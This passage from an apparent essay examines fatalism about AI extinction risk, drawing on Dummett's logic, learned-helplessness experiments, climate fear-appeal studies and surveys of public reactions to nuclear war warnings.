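Dummett's diagnosis is more exact. Suppose a woman goes to the shelter and survives a bomb that flattens her house. The fatalist says that since she survives, she survives even if she stays at home. Dummett accepts this only in the sense of "if" used in elementary logic, where "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false or B is true. But since she did not stay at home, "if she stays at home, she dies" is also true in that sense. A precaution works when a person survives if she takes it and dies if she does not. The fatalist's claim is compatible with this, so he cannot conclude that the shelter was unnecessary.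 In the everyday sense of "if", his claim is false, since she would have died at home.

Dummett accepts the other half of the argument, that if a bomb is going to kill you, your precautions will fail. But this applies only to the precautions you actually take. Similarly, if AI is going to destroy humanity, the efforts people make will prove inadequate, but different efforts might have succeeded.

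Some philosophers have rejected the fatalist's first premise. Aristotle, on the usual reading, held that "there will be a sea battle tomorrow" is neither true nor false today. Dummett answers that the fatalist can easily repair the argument by saying that the statement is going to become either true or false. It is better to accept the premise and point out that effort can change which of the two cases we are in.

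None of this proves that people can prevent an AI catastrophe. Extinction might happen whatever anyone does, like mortality in Chrysippus's example. Someone who believes that rivalry between companies and governments will defeat every attempt to slow AI down holds roughly that view. But logic alone gives no reason to believe it. It is a claim about companies and governments, which evidence can support or undermine, and a person can think it 70% likely instead of certain.

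### When the risk stays high

Suppose the chance of extinction is 10% and a safety programme would cut it to 8%. Out of 1,000 possible futures, humanity would die out in 100 without the programme and in 80 with it, so the programme would prevent one in five extinctions. Counting only the 8 billion or so people alive today, a reduction of two percentage points would save 160 million lives on average.

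Yet in most of these futures the programme makes no difference. In 900 of them humanity would have survived anyway, and in 80 it dies out regardless. The fatalist describes those 980 futures correctly and leaves out the 20 in which the programme saves everyone. Nobody can tell in advance which kind of future they are in. (The count assumes that the programme never causes an extinction. If it prevented 25 and caused 5, the risk would still fall to 8%.)

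After all that work, the estimate would still be 8%, or about one in twelve. Anyone who judges the programme by whether the danger has gone away will think it failed.

Fatalists have a better case about what one person can do. Suppose the programme exists only because a million people campaigned for it, each contributing equally. Then each campaigner lowered the chance of extinction by one in 50 million, an effect nobody could detect.

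Political change is rarely proportional to effort. If a legislator takes one more step towards regulation for every 10,000 letters she receives, most letters achieve nothing and a few achieve a whole step each. Someone who has no idea how many letters have arrived has about a one-in-10,000 chance of sending a decisive one, so on average a letter does as much good as if each one moved her 1/10,000 of a step. This reasoning fails when people know roughly how much support a campaign has. If it has already won, or is hopelessly short of support, another letter may do nothing.

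Multiplying one in 50 million by 8 billion lives gives an expected 160 lives saved per campaigner, which would make a few evenings of campaigning among the best things most people ever do. Many will distrust that calculation, with some reason, because it multiplies a chance too small for anyone to estimate by an enormous stake, which brings it close to fanaticism in the decision-theoretic sense. But a person can reject it without becoming a fatalist. She may reasonably decide to spend the evening with her children and still believe that a million campaigners would matter. She would be wrong to conclude that the campaign achieves nothing because her own part is tiny. If all the campaigners reasoned that way, the risk would stay at 10%, whereas their million tiny parts together would lower it by two points.

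The share also varies from person to person. If 3,000 laboratory employees could achieve the same reduction by refusing certain work, each would account for a reduction of one in 150,000, over 300 times as much as each of the million campaigners. Coxon addressed his appeal to people in that position.

### Shocks that dogs could not stop

People can see what is wrong with the fatalist's argument and still feel that nothing they do matters. *From helplessness to controllability*, a 2023 review, reports that the best-known research on that feeling began by accident. At the University of Pennsylvania, the graduate students Russell Leaf and Bruce Overmier exposed dogs to 64 electric shocks, each paired with a tone. They later placed the dogs in a box where jumping over a low barrier let them escape a shock. Dogs that had not been shocked before learned to jump very easily, but most of the previously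 shocked dogs never learned.

Perhaps the shocks had simply exhausted the dogs. Two other graduate students, Martin Seligman and Steven Maier, designed an experiment that could tell exhaustion from lack of control, and published it in 1967. It had three groups of eight dogs:

- Dogs with control received shocks in a harness and could stop each one by pressing a panel with their heads.
- Dogs without control received as many shocks, lasting as long on average, but pressing the panel did nothing.
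- Unshocked dogs spent time in the harness without any shocks.

A day later all the dogs went into the box with the barrier. Those that had been able to stop the shocks learned to escape about as fast as the unshocked dogs. Six of the eight that had been unable to stop them failed to escape on nearly every trial. Since both shocked groups had received the same shocks, the difference had to come from whether the dogs could control them.

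People behaved similarly in milder experiments. In 1974 Donald Hiroto divided student volunteers into three groups. The first heard a loud noise that they could end by pressing a button four times, the second heard a loud noise that they could not stop, and the third heard no noise. All of them then heard a new noise that they could stop by moving a lever from one side of a box to the other. Students in the first and third groups readily learned to do this, but the typical student in the second group sat and listened. Hiroto and Seligman (1975), in *Generality of Learned Helplessness in Man*, found that this passivity also spreads between different kinds of task, for example from insoluble problems to anagrams.

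### How people explain their failures

The theory at this stage was that animals and people stop acting when they learn that their actions make no difference. But it could not explain why some people gave up on everything after a failure while others gave up only on the task at hand. An experiment in the 1976 paper *Learned helplessness, depression, and the attribution of failure* suggested an answer. Depressed students who had failed at unsolvable problems did badly on later anagrams, but they did much better when they blamed the difficulty of the problems instead of their own incompetence.

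In *Learned Helplessness in Humans*, Abramson, Seligman and Teasdale (1978) based a revised theory on how people explain their helplessness. In universal helplessness, people believe that nobody can bring about the result they want, as when a father's child has incurable leukaemia. In personal helplessness, they believe that others could but they cannot, as when a student fails however hard he studies while his classmates pass. The father and the student both stop trying, and the student also thinks less of himself.

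How far the passivity spreads depends on two other features of the explanation. A cause that lasts makes people expect failure next time as well, and a cause that affects many situations makes them expect failure elsewhere. Imagine four campaigners who explain the defeat of the same AI bill in different ways. The theory implies roughly the following:

| Explanation | Who could have succeeded | What the campaigner gives up on |
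|---|---|---|
| "Nobody can stop a technology" | Nobody | Every attempt to control technology, for good |
| "The vote came in the middle of an election" | Nobody, on that occasion | Little beyond this bill |
| "I am useless at politics" | Other people | All political work, with a loss of self-esteem |
| "I don't understand AI law" | Other people | Later AI bills, but not other causes |

Personal and universal helplessness call for different remedies. Abramson and colleagues quote the psychologist Albert Bandura, who pointed out that people who doubt their own ability need to develop skills, whereas people who expect no response need a more responsive environment. Offering a template letter to someone who believes that legislators ignore letters addresses self-efficacy when the person lacks response efficacy. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues' respondents thought governments much better able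 than individual citizens to reduce extinction risk, so they seem personally helpless more than universally helpless.

Abramson and colleagues also argue that helplessness need not involve a mistake. The father is right that he cannot cure his child. People go wrong when they carry the expectation of failure over to situations where effort would work, as Hiroto's students did with the lever.

### Passivity as the default

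In 2016 Maier and Seligman reversed a central part of their own theory. They had assumed that the dogs in their experiments learned that nothing they did mattered. Later brain research, mostly in rats, indicated that prolonged and severe stress makes an animal passive without any learning, by activating serotonin-producing cells in a part of the brainstem called the dorsal raphe nucleus. The animal can instead learn that it has control. When it detects control, part of the prefrontal cortex inhibits those cells and the animal keeps trying to escape. When researchers silenced that part of the cortex with a drug, rats became passive even after shocks they had been able to stop.

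So animals respond passively to prolonged harm by default, and must learn that they can control it. The name "learned helplessness" is still used, though it now describes the phenomenon badly. The older experiments' finding that the dogs were passive still holds, and only the explanation has changed.

Someone who reads that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone has received no shocks and has not tried anything and failed. Under the 1978 theory, even bad experiences make people helpless only if they come to expect that their actions will not affect the outcome. An extinction estimate alone does not create that expectation. Being told "It is coming and nobody can stop it" might, though the classic experiments did not test whether a sentence can have the same effect as an hour of inescapable noise.

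The experiments apply better to people who have repeatedly tried and failed, such as campaigners whose bills keep failing or employees whose warnings managers ignore. *Learned helplessness and learned controllability*, a 2025 review, suggests that past failures may keep people from judging objectively whether a new effort is worthwhile. If the 2016 account carries over to politics, such people need an experience of control more than reassurance. A modest task with a visible result, such as persuading a town council to adopt an AI policy, might then help them more than a speech about hope. This extrapolates a long way from results in rats, and the 2023 review describes its own clinical implications as speculation.

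### Experiments and surveys on inevitability

In 2017 Erika Salomon, Jesse Preston and Melanie Tannenbaum published experiments on "climate change helplessness", the belief that individual action on climate change is useless. Some participants read that actions such as turning down the heating make no meaningful difference. They saw saving energy as less of a moral matter, and had weaker intentions to do it, than participants who read that such actions help. In another experiment, participants who read the helplessness message reported using more energy a week later.

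The message caused these effects, because the researchers decided who read what, but energy use was self-reported. The message was that people's own contributions were negligible, which is also what the fatalist says of a single campaigner, and not that climate change was unstoppable.

In a survey across many countries, published in 2019, Adam Mayer and E. Keith Smith found that people who believed climate change was unstoppable were less inclined to change their behaviour or pay to address it. A survey cannot establish which came first. The belief may discourage people from acting, but people who do not want to pay may also find it convenient to think that paying is useless.

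Writers often explain climate inaction by saying that evolution left humans unable to respond to distant, abstract threats. *Wired to fail* (2026), an August conference abstract, suggests that this explanation may prolong inaction by making it look natural and unavoidable. In the experiment it describes, participants read that explanation, an account of successful climate mobilisation, or an unrelated text, and then answer questions about fatalism, collective efficacy, support for policies and their own intentions. The abstract gives no results. If the explanation does have this effect, popular accounts of how badly people handle the probability of extinction would have it too.

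The closest measured evidence on AI concerns jobs. In *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement*, Granulo, Raff and Fuchs (2026) analysed a survey of 37,079 people in 38 European countries. Respondents tended to think that AI replaces more work than it creates. Those who thought so were less satisfied with democracy and less politically engaged with technology, even after the researchers adjusted for politics and social background.

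Two preregistered experiments then tested whether the belief that AI replaces labour affects political attitudes. Nationally representative samples of 1,202 people in the United Kingdom and 1,200 in the United States received a description of AI as either replacing labour or creating it. Those who received the replacement description reported a greater loss of trust in democracy and were less willing to engage politically with future AI developments.

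The abstract does not give the size of the effect. It also mentions no group that read a neutral description, so the difference could come from the gloomy version discouraging people, the cheerful version encouraging them, or both. Participants stated how willing they were to engage, and nobody observed whether they did. A description of AI as replacing labour is bad news, as is an extinction warning, so the result is some reason to worry that such warnings reduce political engagement. It is weaker evidence that a belief in inevitability causes the reduction, because the description need not say that the future is fixed.

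In the University of Vienna's announcement of the study, Granulo suggests emphasising that AI's course "is not predetermined, but can be shaped through democratic choices". The experiments did not test such a message, and Raff says the team did not study the psychological mechanism. Without knowing the mechanism, nobody can be confident that the message would work.

### Interviews, hearings and therapists' reports

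Other research on AI describes resignation without measuring its effects. *When the Future Feels Foreclosed* (Siebold, Witschas and Mühlhoff, 2026) draws on workshops in 2024 and 2025 with German school students aged 15 to 18. It uses "AI resignation" to mean young people's sense that AI is an overpowering force that leaves them little control over their future. One student had long hoped to become an architect but was no longer sure, expecting AI to do the job soon. Another thought that "we're all just getting dumber" from relying on chatbots.

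The students' accounts of their phones resemble personal helplessness. Many had set limits on their screen time, switched the limits off and blamed their own lack of self-control. Siebold and colleagues put more of the blame on products that companies design to hold attention. They regard resignation as an understandable response to unequal power, not a weakness of character. They also argue that resignation is partly self-fulfilling, because people who think AI is unstoppable keep using systems they distrust and stop asking for alternatives.

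This loop is plausible, but workshop conversations cannot establish it. Siebold and colleagues report no number of participants, no comparison group and no measure of what the students did afterwards. They also cite surveys in which young Germans are more politically engaged than earlier generations, so feeling powerless evidently does not always stop people from acting. The students were worried about careers, learning and phone dependence. Their remarks are evidence of how inevitability feels to some teenagers, but only indirect evidence of how people react to extinction estimates.

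In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed 15 hours of testimony from six hearings on AI that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. She found that industry witnesses often presented AI's development as unavoidable and that senators took up the idea. William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia said that the "AI genie is already out of the bottle", and Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said of a pause in AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen".

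Dummett says we know about the future in two ways, by predicting it from causes and by intending to bring it about. An outsider can predict that Congress will not order a pause, but a senator who is deciding whether to propose one cannot treat his own inaction as a fact he has discovered. Blumenthal was partly predicting what other senators and other countries would do, which is reasonable, but he could still decide how he would vote.

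Leach believes that this kind of talk leads legislators to rule out strong regulation. She sorted passages of testimony into themes, which can show that the idea circulated but not that it changed anyone's vote. Blumenthal thought a pause was unrealistic, but later in 2023 he and the Republican senator Josh Hawley still proposed requiring developers of advanced AI to have a licence. Leach also notes that companies contradicted themselves by describing AI as unstoppable while warning that strict rules would hold it back.

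Therapists' reports are even further from being measurements. *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat* (Coleman, 2026), an article in The Week, collects several from the weeks after Coxon's resignation. Candice Thompson, a therapist in Silicon Valley, told The New York Times that fears about AI now came up regularly in her work, even among clients outside the technology industry. Another therapist, Mark Wilkes, coined "techistential dread" for unease about whether a new advance will help or harm people. The article predicts that the number of clients with such fears will grow exponentially, but gives no figures for the current number.

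These therapists see people who sought help and can pay for it, so we can't tell from their experience how common the fear is in the population. Anxiety also differs from fatalism, since an anxious person may be looking hard for something to do, and seeing a therapist is already an attempt to change something. Many of the worries are not about extinction either. Futurism's *AI Anxiety* describes the Irish psychologist Elaine Ryan, who repeatedly hears the question "Where do I fit now?"

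## Fear, hope and efficacy in climate messages

Therapists meet people who are already alarmed. To learn how an alarming message affects everyone else, researchers have to show it to some people, show others something different, and compare the two groups. They have done this hundreds of times with health risks. More recently they have done it with climate change, where campaigners have long argued over whether to frighten people or encourage them.

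### Controlling the danger or controlling the fear

Many of these studies draw on the extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte published in 1992. It describes what a person does after hearing a frightening message:

1. She judges the threat, meaning how severe the harm would be and how likely it is to happen to her. If it seems minor or remote, she ignores the message.
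2. If the threat seems serious, she becomes afraid and judges her efficacy: whether she can do what the message recommends, and whether doing it would avert the harm.
3. If she answers yes to both questions, she tries to control the danger. She gets vaccinated, for example.
4. If she answers no to either, she tries to control her fear instead. She may deny the risk, avoid the subject or resent whoever brought it up.

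Two smokers can react differently to the same description of lung cancer. One believes that he can quit and that quitting would help, so the description pushes him towards quitting. The other has tried to quit five times and failed, so the more the description frightens him, the more reason he has to stop reading.

An extinction estimate on its own presents listeners with about as severe a threat as there can be and no way to act on it. On Witte's account, many will therefore try to manage their fear, some by deciding that the number is hype. Dismissal and fatalism can thus both come from feeling powerless. But this doesn't establish any particular sceptic's motives. Someone who calls Hubinger's 10% estimate marketing may be managing fear, or may have examined the argument and found it weak.

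### Fifty years of health warnings

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) pooled 127 articles on fear appeals, covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. The experiments ran from 1962 to 2014 (University of Illinois, *There is something to fear*, 2015). Each compared people who saw a fear appeal with people who saw a milder one or none, and measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. Tannenbaum also worked on the climate helplessness experiments.

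On average the fear appeals worked, with an effect of d = 0.29. Here d is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who saw the frightening message scored higher than about 61% of the comparison group, compared with 50% if the message had no effect.

Messages worked better when they presented the harm as both severe and likely to happen to the reader, when they recommended a one-time action, and when more of the audience were women. They also worked better when they included a statement about efficacy, as Witte would expect. The evidence did not support a stronger version of her idea, that frightening people without telling them what to do makes matters worse. Messages without efficacy statements had weaker effects, but Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances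 in which fear appeals backfired.

Very frightening messages also did no worse than moderately frightening ones, although an older theory had predicted they would. Messages in 89 of the 248 studies mentioned death. Terror management theory, which concerns how people defend themselves against thoughts of their own death, makes three predictions about when mentioning death should help or hurt, and the data supported none of them.

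These findings support blunt warnings, but with several qualifications. Dolores Albarracín, the senior researcher, told Medical Xpress (2015) that the effect is small, and that teaching people the skills they need will usually do more than fear alone. She also pointed out that many of the studies compared more frightening content with less frightening content, not frightened people with calm ones. Only 71 of the 248 studies measured fear. The evidence is therefore stronger on the effects of alarming messages than on Witte's claim that fear causes those effects.

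Other researchers read the evidence differently. In their 2013 meta-analysis, *Threatening communication*, Peters, Ruiter and Kok accepted only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and then measured what people did. Six studies qualified, and Tannenbaum and colleagues cite the result as an example of negative effects. Tannenbaum and colleagues' own analysis draws on a very large body of evidence, much of it about attitudes and intentions, while the 2013 analysis is a strict test of Witte's theory based on few studies.

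People do not always act on the attitudes and intentions they report. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured behaviour. It compared flipcharts about tetanus with and without frightening content, and the frightening content made no difference to how many people got vaccinated.

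Most fear-appeal experiments concern health, where the recommended action, such as breast screening, usually protects the person who takes it. People can lower their own risk of dying in a human extinction only by lowering everyone's. Political campaigning also takes repeated effort, and fear appeals worked less well for repeated actions. Climate change is a closer comparison on both counts, since no one can prevent it alone and no single act settles it.

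### What gloomy climate messages change

Early climate research suggested that frightening messages could backfire. *Fear Won't Do It* (O'Neill and Nicholson-Cole, 2009) studied how people in Britain reacted to pictures of climate change. Frightening pictures caught their attention and made the issue seem important, but also left them feeling unable to do anything about it. Pictures of ordinary actions, such as saving energy at home, made them feel more able to act. The study measured reported reactions, not what people did afterwards.

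In *Apocalypse Soon?*, Feinberg and Willer (2011) had people read articles on global warming that ended with either dire consequences or possible solutions. The dire ending increased scepticism about global warming among readers who strongly believed that the world is just. Such readers may find it easier to doubt the science than to accept that innocent people will suffer so badly.

*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) is the largest test, and analysed data from 59,440 people in 63 countries. Each person received, at random, either one of eleven messages or exercises proposed by experts or, for comparison, a passage from *Great Expectations*. One of the eleven, a "doom and gloom" text, told people who worried about polar bears and rising seas that they were "barely scratching the surface of what terrors are possible". Participants given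 this text rated their emotions before and after reading it.

Everyone then rated four statements about climate change and nine policies, and said whether they would share on social media a tip about eating less meat. Finally, they could plant up to eight real trees, one for every page of 60 numbers they searched for a particular pattern, and they could stop at any time.

The doom text raised people's willingness to share by 12.1% (94% credible region 9.8 to 14.6), the most of the eleven messages, and did so even among people who mostly didn't believe in climate change. The best message for strengthening belief raised it by 2.3%, and the best for policy support, which had people write a letter to someone in the next generation, raised it by 2.6%. Averaged over everyone, none of the eleven reduced support for climate policy.

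Among people whose initial belief in climate change was between 0 and about 65 on a 100-point scale, the doom text reduced support for climate policy, which fits Feinberg and Willer's result fairly well. These sceptics hardly changed the average effect because most participants were above that range, with an average initial belief of 85.7. A backfire among doubters would matter more for AI extinction, since many people start out doubtful about it.

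The doom text also reduced the number of trees people planted. Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest that learned helplessness might be the reason, since a person who has just read about overwhelming catastrophe may see little point in planting a tree, but they leave this for later research to examine. Another possible explanation is that the messages that reduced planting also took the longest to get through, which left people with less patience for the number-searching task. After the researchers adjusted for time, five of the eleven messages increased planting, but the doom text did not.

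Witte's model doesn't fit these results neatly. The doom text offered no solution, yet sharing went up. People did have an action within reach, though, since sharing takes one click and the tip called eating less meat an "easy way" to fight climate change. But the tree task similarly assured people that planting trees is among the best ways to combat climate change, and planting still went down. Perhaps the effect depends on how much effort the action takes.

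### When acting takes effort

Two more experiments measured what people did rather than what they said. For *Experimental evidence on the role of framing, difficulty and domain-similarity*, Köbrich León, Picard and Schobin (2024) had a journal accept their hypotheses and methods before they collected data. In the first of their three studies, 5,492 Germans read one of four articles. One was on an unrelated subject, and another neutrally described a project to build an app showing the climate impact of food. The other two added a paragraph to that description, either condemning inaction ("stop being inactive") or praising people who help the planet. Readers could then help the project, unpaid, by sorting up to 30 food pictures, and could later sign a real petition to the German parliament by giving their name and address.

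The negative paragraph was more a reproach than a prediction. It made readers in a pilot feel guilt and shame, so it is a different kind of gloomy message from the "terrors" in the 63-country study.

In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) tried to make climate messages more vivid. They showed American parents two versions of 2050, one in which society had acted on climate change and one in which it had not. Some parents read about both in a formal report. Others read AI-written letters in the voice of a stranger living in 2050 or of their own child as an adult. Afterwards, each parent could donate a 50-cent bonus to a tree-planting charity.

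| Study | Message | Action | Difference from comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vlasceanu and colleagues | Doom and gloom | Searching numbers to plant trees | Fewer trees |
| Köbrich León and colleagues | Condemning inaction | Sorting pictures | −2.4 points (−5.5 to 0.8) |
| | Condemning inaction | Signing the petition | −1.1 points (−4.4 to 2.3) |
| | Praising action | Sorting pictures | −2.3 points (−5.4 to 0.9) |
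| | Praising action | Signing the petition | +0.3 points (−3.1 to 3.6) |
| Powdthavee and colleagues | Letter from a stranger | Donating the bonus | +3 points (−2 to 9) |
| | Letter from one's child | Donating the bonus | +4 points (−2 to 10) |

Points are percentage points of people who took the action, and ranges are 95% confidence intervals. None of the German or American differences is statistically significant. Köbrich León and colleagues pooled their three studies (10,670 people) and found that the reproachful text slightly reduced participation in the picture task.

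In the same German experiment, the researchers highlighted the button for accepting the task for some people and the button for declining or leaving it for others. Making it easier to take part raised participation by 37 percentage points, many times more than any wording did. A campaign that wants people to write to legislators should probably worry less about its tone than about how many steps the letter takes.

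Powdthavee and colleagues' result is a little less secure. They analysed only parents who had read about both futures, 1,654 of the 2,422 who passed their checks. This left 659 people in the group that read the formal report, but only 515 and 480 in the two groups that read letters. If the groups began at roughly equal size, far more people gave up on the letters, and those who finished them may have been unusually patient or sympathetic. Even so, the letters did not detectably raise donations or support for climate policy.

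### Adding efficacy to a warning

If a frightening warning also needs to make readers feel able to act, an obvious remedy is to reword it. A group of scientists ended the 2024 State of the Climate report with a bleak passage. In *A Psychological and Linguistic Analysis of The 2024 State of the Climate*, Markowitz, Slovic and Slovic (2025) asked a chatbot to make readers feel more capable while changing as few words as possible. It replaced the statement that humanity's future "hangs in the balance" with one that it "rests in our capable hands".

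In the first study, 403 Americans read one version or the other. Among Democrats, the new version produced stronger intentions to act (p = .026) and a stronger sense of control (p = .040). Among Republicans, it made no significant difference. Those p-values are only just under the conventional threshold of .05, and the researchers tested several outcomes in each party, so one or two such results could easily be due to chance. The second study, with 702 people, repeated the comparison and added a newspaper-style summary and a group that read nothing. The overall differences were not significant, but in both parties, readers of the newspaper version reported a stronger sense of control than people who read nothing.

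Markowitz and colleagues attribute the result to entrenched political opinion and too much existing information, though they measured neither. They also admit that their change to the text may have been too weak. That seems likely, since the new wording tells readers that their hands are capable but gives no evidence of it.

Hart and Feldman (2016), in *The Influence of Climate Change Efficacy Messages and Efficacy Beliefs*, were more specific. They separated three beliefs that a person needs before political action makes sense:

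- Internal efficacy is the belief that I understand the issue and am able to take part.
- External efficacy is the belief that the government responds to people like me.
- Response efficacy, in their narrower use of the term, is the belief that the policy would work if the government adopted it.

They randomly assigned 1,426 Americans to read nothing or to read one of six versions of a news story about the effects of climate change. Each version included a paragraph that was either encouraging or discouraging about one of the three beliefs. Participants used seven-point scales to rate the beliefs and how likely they were to contact officials, join a protest, sign a petition, volunteer or donate.

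Only two of the six paragraphs clearly changed the belief they addressed. Reading in a news story that many people are able to take political action raised internal efficacy from 4.51 to 4.87. Reading that the government ignores public demands lowered external efficacy from 3.35 to 3.02, but reading that it responds left external efficacy almost unchanged, at 3.36.

People who scored one point higher on internal, external or response efficacy had intentions to act that were 0.28, 0.29 or 0.37 points stronger, respectively, after Hart and Feldman adjusted for politics, environmental values and background. These are correlations, because the study randomised the stories and not the beliefs. The encouraging story about internal efficacy raised intentions by only about 0.09 points on the seven-point scale through its effect on that belief.

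However, once the researchers controlled for efficacy beliefs, people who had read that political action is difficult reported somewhat stronger intentions to act (by 0.26 points) than people who had read nothing. Perhaps hearing about an obstacle annoyed some readers into wanting to overcome it. Admitting that a problem is hard to solve does not necessarily put people off.

The 63-country study also tested efficacy, using a text about successful collective action, such as the restoration of the ozone layer and local protests that led American states to build charging networks for electric cars. The text strengthened belief even among sceptics and raised policy support among people with moderate to high belief, but it did not increase tree planting. It may have done better than a reassuring phrase because it gave real examples.

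### Whether hope works better

Replacing fear with hope can make readers less motivated to act. In *A Cautionary Note About Messages of Hope*, Hornsey and Fielding (2016) found that good news about progress in cutting carbon emissions had this effect because it lowered readers' sense of risk.

This fits Witte's model, in which people act only if they see a serious threat and believe they can do something effective about it. News that emissions are under control may suggest that effort works, but it also suggests that someone else has already made the effort. Hart and Feldman describe a similar trade-off in an earlier study. Positive efficacy information generally made readers more hopeful and less afraid. Since hopeful people and frightened people were both more inclined to political action, the increase in hope and the decrease in fear had opposite effects on that inclination.

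The other experiments don't favour hope either. The German text that praised climate action did no better than the one that condemned inaction. Powdthavee and colleagues' letters included an attractive future, and parents who read them cared more about people living in 2050 than parents who read the report did. But they also rated the good future as less likely, by 0.42 points out of seven when the letter came from a stranger and 0.30 when it came from their child. Perhaps the attractive description made the future harder to believe in. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so it needs repeating.

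Neither hope nor fear works better as a general rule. "Things are going well" and "people like you have changed things like this before" are both hopeful, but only the first makes the danger seem smaller. A speaker who wants people to act on AI risk has a reason to prefer the second, provided it is true.

### Warning people about doom messages

Some researchers have tried to protect audiences from gloom through psychological inoculation, which is modelled on vaccination. They warn people that someone may try to manipulate them and show them weak examples of the manipulation, hoping they will recognise it later.

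O'Boyle, Shores and van der Linden (2026), in *Psychological inoculation against climate doom*, showed 521 British adults either a short video about emotional manipulation in headlines or a video about drawing. The first video included climate examples, such as replacing "climate crisis" with "climate apocalypse". Participants then scrolled through a simulated social media feed with four doom headlines, four standard climate headlines and four headlines on other subjects. They rated how manipulative each climate headline was, from 1 to 7, and how often they intended to take nine steps to cut their own emissions.

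Participants who had seen the inoculation video rated the doom headlines 5.34 for manipulativeness on average, against 4.40 in the other group, while both groups rated the standard headlines about 3.3. Those who had seen it were better at telling the two kinds apart (d = 0.68, a much larger effect than that of the average fear appeal). They also disliked and flagged the doom headlines more, and shared them less. The video worked about equally well on the left and the right.

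O'Boyle and colleagues also report that participants who found the doom headlines more manipulative had weaker intentions to cut their emissions, by 0.13 points for each point of perceived manipulation. They argue from this that doom messages may undermine action and that communicators should reconsider using them.

The evidence that perceived manipulation weakens people's intentions to cut emissions is thin. Every participant saw the doom headlines, so the experiment had no comparison group without them. People who already doubt climate change will probably find alarming headlines manipulative and also have little wish to cut emissions, without either causing the other. The experiment also contains some evidence against a causal link. The video raised perceived manipulation by 0.94 points. If that perception weakened intentions at the rate O'Boyle and colleagues estimate, intentions should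 have fallen by about 0.12 points. Instead, they were 0.04 points higher in the inoculated group, at 3.32 against 3.28 on a five-point scale.

Inoculation would also be risky to use for AI. The participants judged whether a headline was manipulative, not whether it was true. "Climate apocalypse" exaggerates what most climate scientists expect, so distrusting it is reasonable. But Coxon and Hubinger chose words like "kill us all" because they meant them. A video that taught people to distrust frightening language about AI would make them distrust honest estimates as much as exaggerations, and anyone who wanted the public to ignore both could fund one.

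### From climate to AI

Some of these findings probably carry over to AI. Gloomy messages made people share more but did not make them work harder, and there is no obvious reason to expect otherwise here. The 150 million views of Coxon's post are therefore weak evidence that many people acted on it. The political actions that Hart and Feldman asked about, such as contacting officials, joining a protest and volunteering, are also the ones open to someone worried about AI. Their result on external efficacy matters for anyone who tells audiences that AI companies have captured governments, since that message seems much easier to convey than its opposite.

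A large difference is that climate communicators can point to events people remember. In the 63-country study, the message that most increased belief in climate change described two recent natural disasters in the reader's region and had readers write about how such events would affect their family. People warning of extinction by AI have no such events to point to, and most of the public knows AI as a chatbot that helps with their email.

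People worried about climate change can also take familiar personal steps, such as eating less meat, flying less or turning down the heating. There is no equivalent for the risk of extinction from AI, because someone who stops using chatbots hardly changes what the leading companies are building. People worried about AI have to rely almost entirely on political and collective action, where people feel least effective. Hart and Feldman note that even on climate change, only about 10% of Americans had ever asked a government official to act.

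Partial success is also easier to describe for climate change than for extinction risk, because a small cut in the chance of extinction has no such visible benefit. Every tenth of a degree of warming that people prevent spares some people harm, so a campaigner can honestly promise that a small victory will do some good.

In the 63-country study, some participants read that 99% of climate scientists agree that the planet is warming, mainly because of human activity. No comparable claim about AI extinction would be true, so warnings about it have to include the uncertainty, and doubters can find distinguished scientists who share their doubts.

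The same lack of agreement might give AI messages one advantage over climate messages. Markowitz and colleagues suspect that Americans have heard so much about climate change, and are so firmly split by party, that reading another paragraph about it makes little difference. Views on extinction from AI are newer and less partisan, though YouGov found a gap between liberals and conservatives in 2026, which suggests this may not last.

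## What warnings of nuclear war did to the public

Scientists have warned the public for about eighty years that nuclear weapons could end civilisation, which makes this the longest record of how people live with such a warning. There is little research on it for such a long period. *People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons* (Kause, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) found 256 English-language studies published since 1987. Only 57 had samples that represented a general population, nine looked at activists, and just four were preregistered. Much of the best evidence comes from the early 1980s, when fear of nuclear war was high and psychologists were eager to measure it.

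### Expecting ruin and carrying on

In *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, Fiske (1986) reviewed more than fifty studies, mostly surveys of American adults. On average, people in Pittsburgh put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetime at one in three, and people in Chicago at one in two. About 70% of Americans rated their own chances of surviving such a war as poor, up from 40% in the 1950s. The average person therefore saw roughly a one-in-three chance of dying in a nuclear attack, which is higher than most estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction.

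Poll results on the likelihood of nuclear war depend on the question, as they do for AI. About half of Americans told Gallup that nuclear war was unlikely in the next ten years. Yet *Remember! it's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012) mentions a poll from late 1981 in which three-quarters of respondents expected one within a few years.

People told interviewers that the prospect of nuclear war frightened and saddened them, but most seldom thought about it. A mutual freeze on nuclear weapons had 77% support, which hardly varied with age, sex, income or education. Almost nobody wrote to a legislator, gave money or signed a petition. Fiske compares the average citizen to a friend of hers who had a one-in-three chance of dying of cancer, believed she could do nothing about it, and lived normally. Some people called the friend brave, and others said she was in denial.

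Activists differed from other people less in their opinions than in how they imagined nuclear war and in their belief that citizens working together could influence the government. They thought about nuclear war for several minutes a day and pictured burning buildings and dismembered bodies, while others imagined "destruction" in general. Their friends and families also tended to support them. Some studies found them more worried and angrier than average, but less hopeless. The surveys can't show that believing in their influence made people active, because campaigning with supportive people may also strengthen that belief.

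Survivalists, who built shelters and stored food, also thought about nuclear war, but they believed that nobody could prevent it and that they could live through it, and they reported little worry.

Fatalism also took more than one form. Fiske cites a survey that sorted people by their attitude to the threat. "Hedonists" thought nuclear war very likely and saw that as a reason to enjoy themselves now. "Altruistic fatalists" thought it quite possible and believed it could not be prevented, so they meant to do some good in the meantime. They were not very anxious.

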